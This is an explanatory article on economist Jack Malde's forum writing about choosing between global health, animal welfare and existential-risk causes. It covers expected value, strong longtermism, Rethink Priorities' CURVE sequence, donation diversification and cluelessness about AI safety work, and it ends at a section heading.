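# Jack Malde on prioritizing AI and existential risk over global health and animal welfare

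## What is Jack Malde comparing, and why does the choice of cause matter?

Jack Malde is an economist and policy researcher in Washington, DC, who works on how AI affects the economy and jobs. Malde has worked on AI economic policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, and at the Windfall Trust, which CSIS describes as a "policy accelerator" preparing governments and societies for AI's economic impacts (*Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*). An older Bipartisan Policy Center staff page, *Jack Malde*, lists Malde's field there as immigration and workforce policy, after jobs in consulting and at the Confederation of British Industry. As of October 2026, Malde's stated focus is how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI so that the long-term future goes better. Malde also has some sympathy for the view that improving the futures in which humanity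 survives may matter at least as much as preventing extinction.

Malde has also written on the Effective Altruism Forum since October 2020, under the names jackmalde, JackM and JKM. Much of that writing is about which of the world's problems people should work on, or give money to, if they want to do as much good as they can.

### The ideas behind the comparison

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement. Its introductory web page, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes it as using reason and evidence to help others as effectively as possible. Its reasoning starts from the fact that nobody can spend the same dollar or working year twice, so a decision to help one group is also a decision not to help another. Most of the movement's practical projects address three broad problems, or cause areas: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk together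 with the long-term future.

These causes are hard to compare. A bed net may protect a child from malaria this year. A campaign against battery cages might help many more animals, but it might also fail, and the value of success depends on how much a hen's suffering counts. Work on preventing an engineered pandemic probably won't affect whether humanity survives, but it has a small chance of preventing extinction. Effective altruists usually compare such options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in a hundred chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 50.

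Existential risk is the risk of an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which humanity dies out. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. As one of Malde's examples shows, people can care fairly little about extinction but a great deal about such a dictatorship.

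Strong longtermism is the view that in the most important choices we face, the best option is mainly determined by effects on the far future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, build it from two premises. The first is that astronomically many people could live in the future, and even conservative estimates of the expected number are enormous. The second is that all the consequences of our actions matter, and how much they matter doesn't depend on when they happen. The paper that made the position prominent was Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Thornley's *Summary* of it separates a claim about the value of our actions from a claim about what we should do.

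### Arjun, Maryam and the six cause areas

On January 28, 2021 Malde set out a general argument about choosing among causes. Writing as JKM (2021), in *Important Between-Cause Considerations*, Malde called the choice of cause arguably one of the most important decisions an effective altruist makes, because some causes may be astronomically more valuable than others. The post divides the field into six:

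- reducing extinction risk;
- other work on the long-term future;
- near-term work for animals;
- near-term work for humans;
- global priorities research, which studies how to choose among causes;
- movement building, which brings more people and money into effective altruism.

An "important between-cause consideration" is an idea that many effective altruists take seriously and that a person needs in order to choose among these six causes. Malde listed 38 under ten headings, with topics ranging from population ethics and speciesism to economic growth and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Ten of them concern longtermism.

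Two invented characters show how such an idea could sway someone. Arjun studies economics and wants to improve health in poor countries. Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a shallow pond has persuaded Arjun that small sacrifices can transform distant lives. Longtermism has never appealed to Arjun, who holds the person-affecting view that we should make people's lives go well but have no comparable reason to make sure that more people exist. Extinction therefore seems no special tragedy. Then Arjun reads a blog summary of Greaves and MacAskill's paper and learns that, beyond preventing extinction, longtermism includes improving the lives of whoever does exist in the future, for instance through better institutions. Someone with a person-affecting view can want that too. After a month of reading, Arjun finds longtermism plausible but isn't convinced that it is true.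 Because the stakes seem so high, Arjun leaves global health anyway to research long-term interventions that would make sense even on a person-affecting view.

Maryam wants to find the best ways to improve human mental health and knows from experience how bad depression can be. A friend recommends Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which argues that discriminating by species is no different from discriminating by race or sex. Maryam can't fault the argument. She reads more about factory farming and switches to that cause, which seems more important and more neglected.

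Malde argued that people who encounter more information and more credible arguments should, on average, make better decisions. Malde didn't claim to share either character's views or to be certain that either had chosen better. Malde's own history by then resembled both stories. Malde had moved from global health to ending factory farming, then became "quite unsure" as longtermism came to seem more serious. In January 2021, Malde had no strongly held preferred cause.

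Malde had written that someone like Arjun, who is confident in a person-affecting view, can set extinction risk aside without asking how likely extinction is. A commenter, MichaelA, corrected this, noting that extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which is bad on anybody's view, so its probability is worth considering at least briefly. Other existential risks, such as an inescapable dystopia, could still be a high priority for him.

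### Do causes really differ that much?

The case for studying causes before projects depends on causes differing more in effectiveness than the projects within them. Suppose the best cause does a thousand times as much good per dollar as another, while projects within each cause vary only tenfold. Then even a poor project in the better cause would do more good per dollar than an excellent one in the other. Malde assumed a similar pattern, writing that differences within the six areas are probably less astronomical than differences between them, and recommended settling on a cause first and then reading only within it. Malde gave no numbers, and had drawn the six categories partly to allow for large differences between them. Another commenter, Bella Forristal, shared the intuition but asked for the reasoning.

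MichaelA doubted both halves of the assumption. People have to act on what they can find out, and even after a thousand hours of good reading, they would still be very unsure about the key questions. That uncertainty brings their estimates of different causes' value closer together, though a being with superhuman powers of prediction might well see astronomical differences. Projects within a cause also vary widely, because every cause contains some that do harm, through naivety or damage to reputations, as well as its best ones.

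Malde replied that the harmful and mediocre projects were irrelevant because the comparison should be between the best intervention in one cause and the best in another. That is right for ranking causes. MichaelA answered that if the options that look best within a cause also turn out, on closer study, to differ a great deal, then comparing causes takes time away from choosing among those options, which matters about as much. It may then make sense to stop comparing causes early, pick one on a best guess, do excellent work in it and trust others to cover the rest.

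Under this pressure, Malde gave up much of the original claim within two days. On January 29, Malde conceded that nobody could yet say with much confidence whether near-term work for animals or near-term work for humans was far better. Malde still expected astronomical differences that people could discover, but only between three broader groups: causes outside effective altruism, its short-term causes, and its long-term causes. Malde now argued that there was a good chance long-term work had a vast advantage, because Toby Ord, MacAskill and Greaves had all argued that it did and few other prominent effective altruists had disputed it. Malde admitted that this argument from humility and deference was "quite different" from the one in the post.

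MichaelA wasn't sure those philosophers would go so far in practice. MichaelA imagined assigning a random person inclined towards effective altruism either to a random intervention that looks good from a longtermist perspective or to a random near-term intervention for animals. MichaelA was over 95% confident that Ord, MacAskill and Greaves would not consider the long-term assignment more than a million times as good, and found factors of ten or of hundreds much more plausible. Long-term projects can backfire, and may do more damage when they do because they are closer to important decisions. Near-term projects also have long-run effects, such as changing economic growth or how widely people extend moral concern. Malde accepted on January 30 that the gap was probably smaller than the post had suggested when it came to placing a particular person, and no longer held that everyone should know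 all the considerations.

A factor of a hundred is still large, since a year spent on the better cause would do as much good as a century spent on the other. So the concession means Malde can't call the difference "astronomical", at least for individual careers, but it weakens his practical point much less.

Some evidence on how much interventions within a cause differ in impact came in December 2023, when Vasco Grilo added to the thread an analysis by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Todd guessed that in a field with reasonably good data, using the data to find the best interventions multiplies a person's impact by perhaps 3 to 10 compared with picking at random, though he had heard much larger figures from some effective altruists. A small spread within causes makes the choice among causes relatively more important, which supports Malde's argument. But as Grilo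 noted, Todd had good data only for near-term work on humans. The result doesn't show how much long-term projects differ from one another, and it doesn't measure the differences between causes.

### Who has to do the thinking?

Causes could differ enormously without every effective altruist needing to study why. Malde anticipated several versions of this objection. He answered the complaint that the reading takes too long by calling for short videos, simplified write-ups and online courses. In response to the suggestion that people already know the material, he cited a Facebook group poll about "complex cluelessness", the problem of having reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. The most common response was "I'm not aware of the concept". This informal poll is weak evidence that people don't know the 38 items on Malde's list, because it covered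 only one of the more technical ones. A commenter named rootpi, who felt only adjacent to the movement, also reported broad familiarity with the whole list. Malde conceded to rootpi that introducing newcomers to effective altruism was, for the time being, more important than educating those already in it.

New considerations will also keep appearing, so the process has no natural end. Malde agreed that people have to decide at some point. Those who expect to change their minds again could choose work that stays useful whichever cause they end up favoring, such as global priorities research, movement building, or earning money to give away later.

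MichaelA imagined a movement of 100,000 people, with 20,000 working on problems like AI safety and nuclear security, 20,000 on animal welfare, 20,000 on global health, and so on. A member on track to advise a future US president on nuclear policy might do more good by learning more about it than by reading about animal sentience. This seems hard to deny for a large movement, and MichaelA granted that comparing causes matters more while the movement is small.

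Malde wrote that it wasn't clear how other people could defer to those who have thought hardest about which cause to choose. Someone who tried would probably become a longtermist, since most prominent effective altruists seemed to be longtermists. But Malde thought that in practice people don't want to defer on their choice of cause, and that they should be well informed if they are going to decide for themselves. People's reluctance to defer doesn't show that deferring would be a mistake.

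Todd replied the day after the post appeared and wanted something much shorter than 38 items. It would cover only the five to ten questions that most affect the choice of cause, so that people could think it through without taking on "every big issue in philosophy". Todd recognized that this would be difficult because experts disagree about which questions those are, and the answer varies with a person's starting views. Malde liked the idea and published a draft flowchart on January 3, 2022.

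Readers of the chart reach a cause by answering a series of ethical and empirical questions, such as whether humans have special status and whether we can influence the future. The draft assumes that consequences are what matter and that well-being makes them good or bad. Malde wanted each box to open a short reading guide, and wrote a sample for the question about influencing the future. Commenters pointed out that yes-or-no answers can be too coarse. The chart led people to long-term causes if they thought future people as morally important as those alive now, but someone who gave future people a thousandth of the weight could still find the future hugely important, because there may be so many of them. Malde agreed, and said the guidance would deal with such cases. The project went no further. Mo Putera, who had used the chart and called it excellent, later asked about updates and was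 told that interest "seemed to be somewhat limited".

Putera told that story in July 2025 under Tremlett's (2025) *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll*, which asked forum users whether it is possible to prioritize rationally between causes without engaging deeply with philosophical issues. Malde voted "80% disagree" on July 15, 2025 (JackM, *All of JackM's Comments + Replies*), and gave two reasons. The first was that philosophical positions have clear implications for what to prioritize, so it is hard to see how anyone could set priorities while ignoring them. The second was that intelligent, altruistic people disagree about these positions, often because they value different things, and Malde wrote, "I don't think you can defer on your underlying values".

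Others in the poll thought the bar was too high. Evan Fields pointed out that people don't need deep philosophy to believe that children dying is bad, and that someone who wants fewer children to die can already do some prioritizing. This works within global health but doesn't help someone choose between children and hens, which is the kind of choice Malde has in mind. David Mathers defended deference, arguing that giving the right weight to the views of people who know more can be rational, even for someone who can't explain philosophically why that weight is right. Malde's point about values is a good answer to Mathers when the disagreement is about whether an animal's pain counts as much as a person's. It is weaker when the disagreement is about facts, such as the likelihood of an extinction-level pandemic this century, and choosing a cause nearly always involves both.

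## Does expected value favour reducing existential risk?

In January 2021 Malde defended long-term work partly by pointing to the philosophers who favored it. Two months later, in *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, Malde (2021) set out their reasoning and answered common objections. He said he wasn't trying to convert anyone, and ended with two problems he thought longtermists still had to face.

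### From a vast future to attractor states

Malde takes the argument from Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper. It starts from longtermism's two premises, that the expected future is vast and that all times matter equally. Given these, it is at least plausible that we can do more expected good by influencing the very long run than by influencing the next few decades, even though distant effects are harder to foresee. Most people who try to do good concentrate on the near term, so any good opportunities to improve the far future are probably still available. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that when we evaluate an action, we can often start by ignoring its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, and use those only to break ties. Malde felt somewhat uneasy about this because it means setting aside people who are suffering now. He added that it applies only while so few people work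 on the long term, since the returns would diminish if everyone did.

Malde thought the argument could still work with a weaker premise about time. He borrowed the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's idea that we may favor the next generation over later ones, much as parents favor their own children. But this partiality should fade quickly, because a remote descendant is no more distant from us than a stranger alive today. Anyone who cares about strangers should therefore care about remote descendants too, and there may be very many of them.

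The obvious objection is that our influence fades, which effective altruists call "washing out". A donation that helps a village this year may make little predictable difference in a century and none in ten thousand years. If the expected difference shrinks fast enough, near-term effects make up most of an action's value. In a later comment, JackM gave washing out as one of two reasons why people in global health generally don't prioritize the far future. The other is that they see long-term work as a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. GiveWell leaves the far future out of the cost-effectiveness estimates it uses to recommend charities.

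Greaves and MacAskill answer with attractor states, conditions of the world that tend to persist for a very long time once entered. Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent. Preventing it this century affects every later century, so the effect doesn't wash out. Longtermists therefore have to estimate the chance of a fairly near event and judge that humanity wouldn't recover from it, but they don't have to forecast politics thousands of years from now. Malde pointed out that nuclear war could happen tomorrow, and that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

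Greaves and MacAskill's other examples include political institutions and advanced AI, which might also last indefinitely and could be better or worse for well-being. Steering towards the better versions makes sense even on Arjun's person-affecting view.

One commenter doubted that survival is an attractor state. If some background risk of extinction remains in every century, such as from asteroids or war, the chance of lasting another thousand centuries becomes tiny, and the far future adds almost nothing to expected value. Another commenter replied that distant space settlements would face largely independent risks, so one would probably survive even if others failed. Malde agreed, and called survival an attractor "to some extent". By November 2023 he had moved closer to the first commenter's view, writing that non-extinction "isn't really a persistent state".

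### The two problems Malde conceded

Even if attractor states exist, people may not be able to steer between them reliably enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this tractability objection as the most serious one to their view. Malde relied on Ord for the claim that we can reduce existential risk more than temporarily, and thought the question needed more research. He was more doubtful about institutions, because reformers would have to work out which ones are better for the very long run and then get them adopted.

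The other problem is fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Malde's example is a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which the future becomes steadily harder to predict. Tarsney found that people who maximize expected value should still be longtermists, though on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. But on some plausible views of the world, this result depends on minuscule probabilities. The uncertain quantities include the chances that we can steer between attractor states at all, that survivors settle space on a large scale, that the future is stable enough for the effect to last, and that settlers build "Dyson spheres", structures that capture most of a star's energy and could support far larger populations than planets do. Malde wrote that if someone isn't comfortable acting on such probabilities,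 the case for longtermism may fail.

### Would a hundred-year plan look any different?

Sam Hilton, who comments as weeatquince and has worked with governments on long-term planning, suggested adding to Malde's list of misconceptions the belief that somebody had already made a thorough case for strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's main claim is about which options are best, and Hilton said it doesn't follow that we should make decisions by thinking about far-future effects. The options that are best in the long run might also be best in the short run, where the evidence is better, and estimating expected effects might be a poor way to make decisions.

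Malde replied that it would be "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the actions with the best short-run effects also had the best long-run effects. He added that even if they did coincide, people should keep the long-run reason in mind. For example, cultivated meat might be the best project in both the short and long run, with the long-run case resting on the idea that people who stop eating animals come to care about them. If researchers then found that giving up meat doesn't change anyone's moral concern, a longtermist would need to reconsider the project, while someone looking only at present suffering would carry on.

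By "short run" Hilton meant a hundred years, which makes the coincidence look less suspicious. He asked Malde to make the best plan for the next 10^100 years, then for 10^50, then for a thousand, then for a hundred. Based on his government work, he guessed that the plan would start to change significantly only at around 50 to 100 years. Few planners look past the first third of the coming century, so the rest of it is almost as neglected as the far future and easier to influence. He compared planning for different horizons to travelling from Britain to Oslo or to Australia, since both trips begin with booking a ticket and getting to the airport.

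Hilton's point about existential risk is strong. With a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe this century, someone who cares only about the next hundred years has ample reason to work on preventing one. But how far ahead people look still affects how much they should give up to reduce the risk. A longtermist may count the value of thousands of centuries instead of one, and so will prioritise reducing existential risk over good alternatives in cases where someone counting only this century won't.

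Another participant, Max, asked why Hilton singled out longtermism when the usual argument for malaria charities also rests on expected effects. Hilton answered that GiveWell's case also draws on evidence such as historical successes, expert opinion and good feedback on results, whereas longtermism had one very strong argument for it and many weak ones against it. Max thought this understated the case for preventing extinction, which also has support from common sense, many moral views and precedents such as asteroid detection. The disagreement was smaller than it looked, since Hilton thought longtermism "likely roughly correct" and Malde granted that the case wasn't as airtight as it could be.

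### What the CURVE sequence changed

In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities published a series of posts called CURVE, short for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". Writing as JKM (2023), in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Malde said that it had opened his eyes to how much the standard argument takes for granted. For existential risk reduction to be far and away the top priority, some or perhaps all of three conditions may have to hold:

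- The value of the future grows fast, for instance because people settle other planets.
- Humanity faces a short period of high risk, followed by low risk. Effective altruists call this the "time of perils" hypothesis.
- The best available interventions have persistent effects, so that they reduce risk for a long time and not just for a few years.

These conditions greatly affect the result. Suppose, for illustration, that each century humanity survives has value v and that this century's risk is Ord's 1 in 6. A project that cuts the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 1 in 60. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 in every later century, the expected value of getting through this one is v(1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + ...) = 6v, so the project gains 6v/60, or 0.1v. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, getting through is worth 1,000v and the same project gains about 16.7v. The table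 adds two variations.

| Illustrative assumption | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Risk stays at 1 in 6 per century | 0.1v |
| Same, but the project cuts the risk by a tenth in every century forever | 0.67v |
| Risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one | 16.7v |
| Risk stays at 1 in 6, but the nth century is worth n³ times v | about 109v |

Persistence alone does little when risk stays high, because humanity soon dies out anyway. If the danger is concentrated in this century, a project only has to last until the danger has passed. Fast growth can make up for high risk, but only under the strong assumption that the tenth century is worth a thousand times as much as the first.

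The CURVE research gave reasons to doubt that the conditions hold. David Rhys Bernard listed 18 premises that the time of perils hypothesis may need, all of them controversial to some degree. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 15%. At 80% each, it would be below 2%. Arvo Muñoz Morán suggested that an intervention's effect on risk is unlikely to last more than 50 years, partly because someone else might have done the same thing shortly afterwards. Malde treats that last point as a separate problem of contingency, which is how far an outcome depends on the intervention. Laura Duffy found that counting only the next few generations doesn't restore the overwhelming advantage of reducing existential risk either. So on plausible assumptions, reducing existential risk may not be orders of magnitude better than the best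 projects in other causes.

In another of the posts, Bernard measured washing out. He used randomized trials in development economics to estimate how quickly uncertainty grows as predictions reach further ahead, and showed that a rational forecaster should give longer-range estimates less and less weight. Malde wasn't sure that results from development programs carry over to other interventions. Vasco Grilo questioned Bernard's assumption about variance. A forecaster combines a new estimate with a prior expectation, and the weight on the estimate is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Bernard held the prior's variance fixed while the estimate's variance grew, so the weight fell. Grilo thought the two variances probably grow at the same rate, which would keep the weight constant.

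By early 2026 Malde, commenting as JackM on an essay about the long-term future, was stressing that surviving this century isn't enough, because without existential security, a state of lasting very low risk, humanity is still on course to die out eventually. MacAskill replied with a list of reasons from the researcher Carl Shulman to think existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilization could stop engineered diseases, space settlements could survive local disasters, and AI systems could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. MichaelDickens thought that a superintelligent AI could work out how to provide security if humanity survived its arrival under fair government. Nobody has observed any of these developments, but several depend on the same advanced technology and would tend to arrive together, so multiplying 18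 separate probabilities probably makes the time of perils look less likely than it is.

Someone who maximizes expected value can favour reducing existential risk without being confident that the future will be safe. In the 2021 thread, Malde cited the economist Martin Weitzman's result that people unsure about future risk should value the distant future as if they lived in the safest world they find plausible. He noted that economists dispute it. In the example above, if there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.1% per century and a 99% chance that it stays at 1 in 6, the project's expected gain is about 0.27v, and more than 60% of it comes from the unlikely safe world. If risk in that world were lower still, an even smaller probability could account for most of the total. So CURVE's criticisms don't refute the expected-value case, but make it more dependent on unlikely scenarios.

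In the 2023 review, Malde wrote that existential risk reduction was "looking increasingly fanatical", and he suspected that most effective altruists were at least uncomfortable with fanaticism. He also saw a gap in the sequence, which had studied extinction but not other events, such as the arrival of advanced AI or digital minds, that might lock in a better or worse future more durably. He said he would still point people towards existential risk reduction, "albeit with a bit more trepidation".

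### Why Malde stays with expected value

CURVE also compared causes under other ways of making decisions, but this didn't change Malde's view. He favors risk-neutral expected value, which gives no extra weight to certainty, and thought the alternatives had worse problems. Contractualism, which asks what each affected person could reasonably object to, can favor spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over spending it to almost certainly save far more. He wrote that risk aversion can lead to plainly bad choices and doesn't even avoid fanaticism.

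Malde cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in support of maximizing expected value. It proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some quantity. But that quantity need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Someone for whom each additional life counts slightly less can also meet the conditions. So the theorem supports maximizing an expectation, but not risk neutrality about lives, which Malde also needs.

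Malde accepts that his theory may be wrong, so he maximizes expected choiceworthiness. He gives each moral theory a probability, scores each action under each theory, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in a theory under which malaria nets score 10 and existential risk work scores 1, and 10% confidence in a theory under which nets score 10 and existential risk work scores 1,000. Nets score 10 overall, and existential risk work scores 100.9. The less probable theory determines the choice because the stakes are higher under it. Malde already puts his highest credence in risk-neutral expected value, and he wrote that if existential risk work is hugely valuable on that theory, it will "swamp" all his other altruistic projects.

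### One charity or several?

The same reasoning led Malde to oppose splitting donations between charities. JKM (2022) argued in *Against philanthropic diversification* that a small donor, whose gift won't fill a charity's budget, should give everything to the charity that looks best, even if it looks only slightly better than the next. Splitting the money makes the donor more likely to do some good but lowers the total good they can expect to do. Malde said that donors who split their money put their own satisfaction ahead of the good of the world.

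He supported this with a coin-toss example from a paper by Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Teruji Thomas. The numbers below measure how good the world turns out to be, with the paper's variable x set to 1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Give to charity A | 20 | 10 |
| Give to charity B | 11 | 21 |

The total value in the world is equally likely to be 20 or 10 if a donor gives to charity A, and 21 or 11 if they give to charity B, so B is better for the world. But the donor's own contribution is certain to be 10 with A, while with B it is either 1 or 21. A cautious donor who focuses on the difference they personally make may therefore choose A.

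The commenter MichaelStJules accepted that this counts against caution about one's own impact, but thought Malde's conclusion went too far, because donors may split their giving for other reasons, such as doubt about which moral theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally probable. One charity scores 4 on the first theory and −1 on the second, another scores −1 and 4, and a compromise charity scores 1 on both. Splitting the money between the first two scores 1.5 on each theory, which beats the compromise and avoids a negative score on either theory. Malde replied that he would probably be indifferent between the split and giving everything to either of the first two. That follows if the theories' scores share a common scale, since all three choices then average 1.5. MichaelStJules doubted that they share one in many cases, and without it Malde can't say that a gain on one theory makes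 up for a loss on the other.

Other replies were more practical. Austin argued that a charity with many donors has steadier income and is less beholden to any one of them. Davidmanheim pointed out that if everyone uses the same method to pick the top charity and nobody coordinates, they may give it more than it can use well.

Malde found few of these points persuasive for his own giving, all of which went to the Long-Term Future Fund. MichaelStJules calculated that the fund's median grant in late 2022 was $8,241.50, small enough for returns to fall quickly at most of the projects it supports. Malde called this relevant. The fund also supports several kinds of long-term work, which doesn't fully match his stated preference for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He liked alignment because it does well on many moral views, including those that prioritise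 reducing suffering, whereas preventing engineered pandemics arguably does very well only if one counts the loss of future happy lives. MichaelA's earlier point about the deaths of everyone then alive also applies to such pandemics.

### Is existential risk an extraordinary claim?

In 2026 another forum user called existential risk an "extraordinary claim" that calls for extraordinary evidence. Malde replied that existential risk is a concept, and that only a specific claim about it can be extraordinary, such as that there is a realistic chance of catastrophe within five years. He thought the objection could make sense if it meant that we should start with a very low probability, because nothing so drastic has ever happened, and that the evidence may be too weak to raise it far. But then the objector was just arguing that the risk is low. Even a low risk could deserve great concern, he added,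 because concern should depend on both the probability and what would be lost. Some people who put the risk at 1% are still extremely worried.

This is a fair reply to someone who would ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe. But the value of working on a risk depends on how much the work lowers it, and evidence that the risk is high doesn't show that a particular project would lower it. A very likely catastrophe may be impossible to prevent, while an unlikely one may be cheap to make even less likely.

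The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure includes only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on a vast future or a time of perils. If a thousand mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would have lowered the risk by one in a million and saved about 8,000 lives in expectation. A reduction that small is enough to trouble people who dislike fanaticism, even if they think the catastrophe itself is quite likely. Gowers's figure also assumes the 0.1% reduction, and someone still has to show that the mathematicians' work would reduce the risk by that much, or at all.

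## Can we judge the effects of AI safety work better than those of global health work?

Researchers have measured how many deaths bed nets prevent, but Malde argued in 2021 that this count may leave out most of a net's effects. His argument draws on Greaves's work on cluelessness, the problem that we can't tell whether an action does more good than harm overall. By 2023 he was more confident about AI safety work than about global health work, even though bed nets seem much easier to judge than work on AI risk.

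### The blurred analysis

Greaves separates simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. In a simple case, an action might have enormous unforeseen effects, but we have no more reason to expect them from one option than from another. In an example Malde borrowed from Phil Trammell, a couple is deciding whether to conceive a child on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. Either child might grow up to do something terrible, but these possibilities cancel out, so the couple can ignore them.

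In a complex case, we can foresee effects in both directions but can't weigh them. In *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, Malde applied this to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for bed nets. Saving lives probably changes population size, which affects economic growth, the climate and the number of farmed animals. Malde thought these indirect effects very likely add up to more than the direct effect of preventing deaths, and that it was "pretty hopeless" to say whether the total is even positive.

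Suppose a donation does 1 unit of good by preventing malaria, and its indirect effects are worth either +100 or −100 units. The donation's expected value is 1 if both outcomes are equally likely, but −1 if the chance of the good outcome is 49%. The donor should give only if that chance is above 49.5%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

Malde asked readers to imagine an omniscient being who does a perfect cost-benefit analysis of giving to AMF, including the effects on growth, climate and animals. The being then blurs out everything except the value of the lives saved and hands the analysis over. Malde wouldn't feel comfortable giving based on the one line he could read, because he would know the blurred lines make up most of the total and might be negative. He thought donors who rely on GiveWell's analysis of AMF are in this position, though he wasn't absolutely sure the criticism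 was right.

The example is a good reason not to be confident that AMF does good overall, but a weaker reason not to donate to it. A donor who has no idea what the hidden effects are could treat their expected value as zero and decide based on the effects they can estimate. To counter this, Malde has to say that we know too much about the hidden effects to set their expected value at zero, but too little to assign any other value.

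Greaves thinks projects aimed at the far future may avoid the problem of cluelessness, because their intended benefit can be large enough to outweigh any side effects. Malde gave alignment research as an example. In 2021 he said only that cluelessness might be less of a problem for longtermists, and that he wasn't sure.

### A matter of degree

Several commenters doubted that simple cases exist. One pointed out that conceiving a child a day later very slightly delays whatever the child adds to economic growth, population and carbon emissions. Another wondered whether hospital staff are more tired on some weekdays, and so more likely to make mistakes during a birth. A third noted that sperm can fertilize an egg for only 12 to 24 hours, so waiting a day may mean no baby at all.

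The first of these commenters wanted to drop the division into two kinds and ask how well the evidence supports a belief, how much the belief would change with further research, and what else people could do with the time. Greaves had called the long-term effects of short-term projects "utterly unpredictable". The commenter thought such language encouraged people to rule out whole categories of work, even though whether to do so depends on questions that research can help answer, such as how accurate long-range forecasts are.

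Malde wasn't sure how much the distinction mattered, and accepted that we might be complexly clueless about when to conceive a child too. He said this doesn't trouble us because people don't have children to do the most good. He still held that effective altruists often can't form precise probabilities where people used to think they could. If cluelessness comes in degrees, though, Malde needs to show that we are less clueless about alignment research than about AMF.

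Even if more research found that AMF's effects were good, that might not justify donating to it. In another forum discussion, a participant applied the "suspicious convergence" argument to a donor who learns that the most important effect of bed nets is faster economic growth. The participant argued that this donor should look for the best way to promote growth, which probably isn't bed nets.

### Is AI safety easier to weigh?

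Malde took a firmer position in a 2023 comment on Rethink Priorities' introduction to its CURVE sequence. He said he struggled to justify global health work at all, because GiveWell-type analyses ignore many foreseeable indirect effects, including those on animals. He thought it very plausible that the animal suffering added by this work outweighed the benefit to people, and said he would have difficulty funding it even if there were nothing else to fund. A detailed analysis might persuade him that giving to global health was better than burning the money, he said, "but we aren't there yet".

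A critic replied that Malde was treating cluelessness as something some projects have and others don't, when it should only affect how confident we are. The critic proposed assuming that the effects nobody has thought of average out to zero, putting probabilities on the ones people have thought of, stopping the analysis after a set time, and acting on the resulting numbers. The critic argued that someone who won't do this can't predict anything, including the results of long-term projects. The critic thought it would be reasonable to conclude that global health work is harmful because of its effects on animals, but irrational to be agnostic about global health without being about equally agnostic about every other cause.

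Malde answered that he didn't have the same difficulty with certain long-term projects, and listed technical alignment research and AI governance first. He struggled to think of a way they could be bad. They might delay the benefits of AI, but he thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument dealt with this. According to that argument, a small increase in the chance of reaching the future safely is worth more than reaching it sooner, because the future could be so long and so large. Malde also based his case on experts' concern about AI. He was confident about other work too, including global priorities research, research into consciousness and work on mental health.

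The critic suggested that AI safety work might do harm. AI safety seemed to have been the impetus for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and perhaps other organizations, which were developing AI in ways that almost everyone outside them considered harmful. It could also be a moral catastrophe if humans succeeded in limiting AI to suit their own preferences. Malde was pretty sure AI organizations would have appeared even if nobody had raised the idea of AI safety. He agreed that limiting AI could mean a catastrophic loss of welfare, but still expected the work to do more good than harm. He argued that we are clueless when we really struggle to weigh good and bad effects, not whenever we can imagine both, and said that "in the case of AI safety, I don't struggle to weigh them".

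Worries about safety could have done harm by bringing talented people and money into AI a few years early, leaving everyone less time to prepare. This could be true even though Malde is probably right that someone would have founded companies to build such a valuable technology anyway. It is very hard to tell whether safety worries sped up AI in this way, because we can't rerun its history without the safety movement. In global health, researchers can at least compare birth rates in many places where child mortality fell.

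The size of the intended benefit doesn't settle whether the work is good either. Successful alignment research would be hugely valuable because so much depends on AI going well, but just as much is at stake if the research backfires. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by one in ten million. If the percentages are reversed, it raises the risk by one in ten million. Counting trillions of future people makes both results matter more but doesn't help us find out which is true. A huge intended benefit can outweigh smaller drawbacks, such as the money spent, but it does much less to offset the chance that the project increases the risk it was meant to reduce.

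Malde can still argue that people who set out to reduce a risk, and who think carefully about how they might fail, are more likely to reduce it than to increase it. This is fairly persuasive for a team that looks for dangerous behavior in existing models, but much less so for founders who want to build powerful AI before someone less careful does. So we may be able to judge the effects of a particular AI safety project better than those of bed nets, but Malde hasn't shown that this is true of the two fields as a whole. He doesn't struggle to weigh the effects of AI safety work, but that may be because he hasn't thought of the important ones.

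The critic and another reader also argued that if more people means more suffering animals, then preventing human extinction should be a worry too. Malde largely accepted this. He leaned towards thinking that reducing extinction risk was good in expectation, but he was "quite uncertain" and didn't let it motivate his own altruistic choices. He cared more about existential risks that could lead to large amounts of suffering, and he valued alignment partly because misaligned AI might cause it. So his confidence in 2023 didn't extend to all work on existential risk.

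### Does saving a life increase the number of animals on farms?
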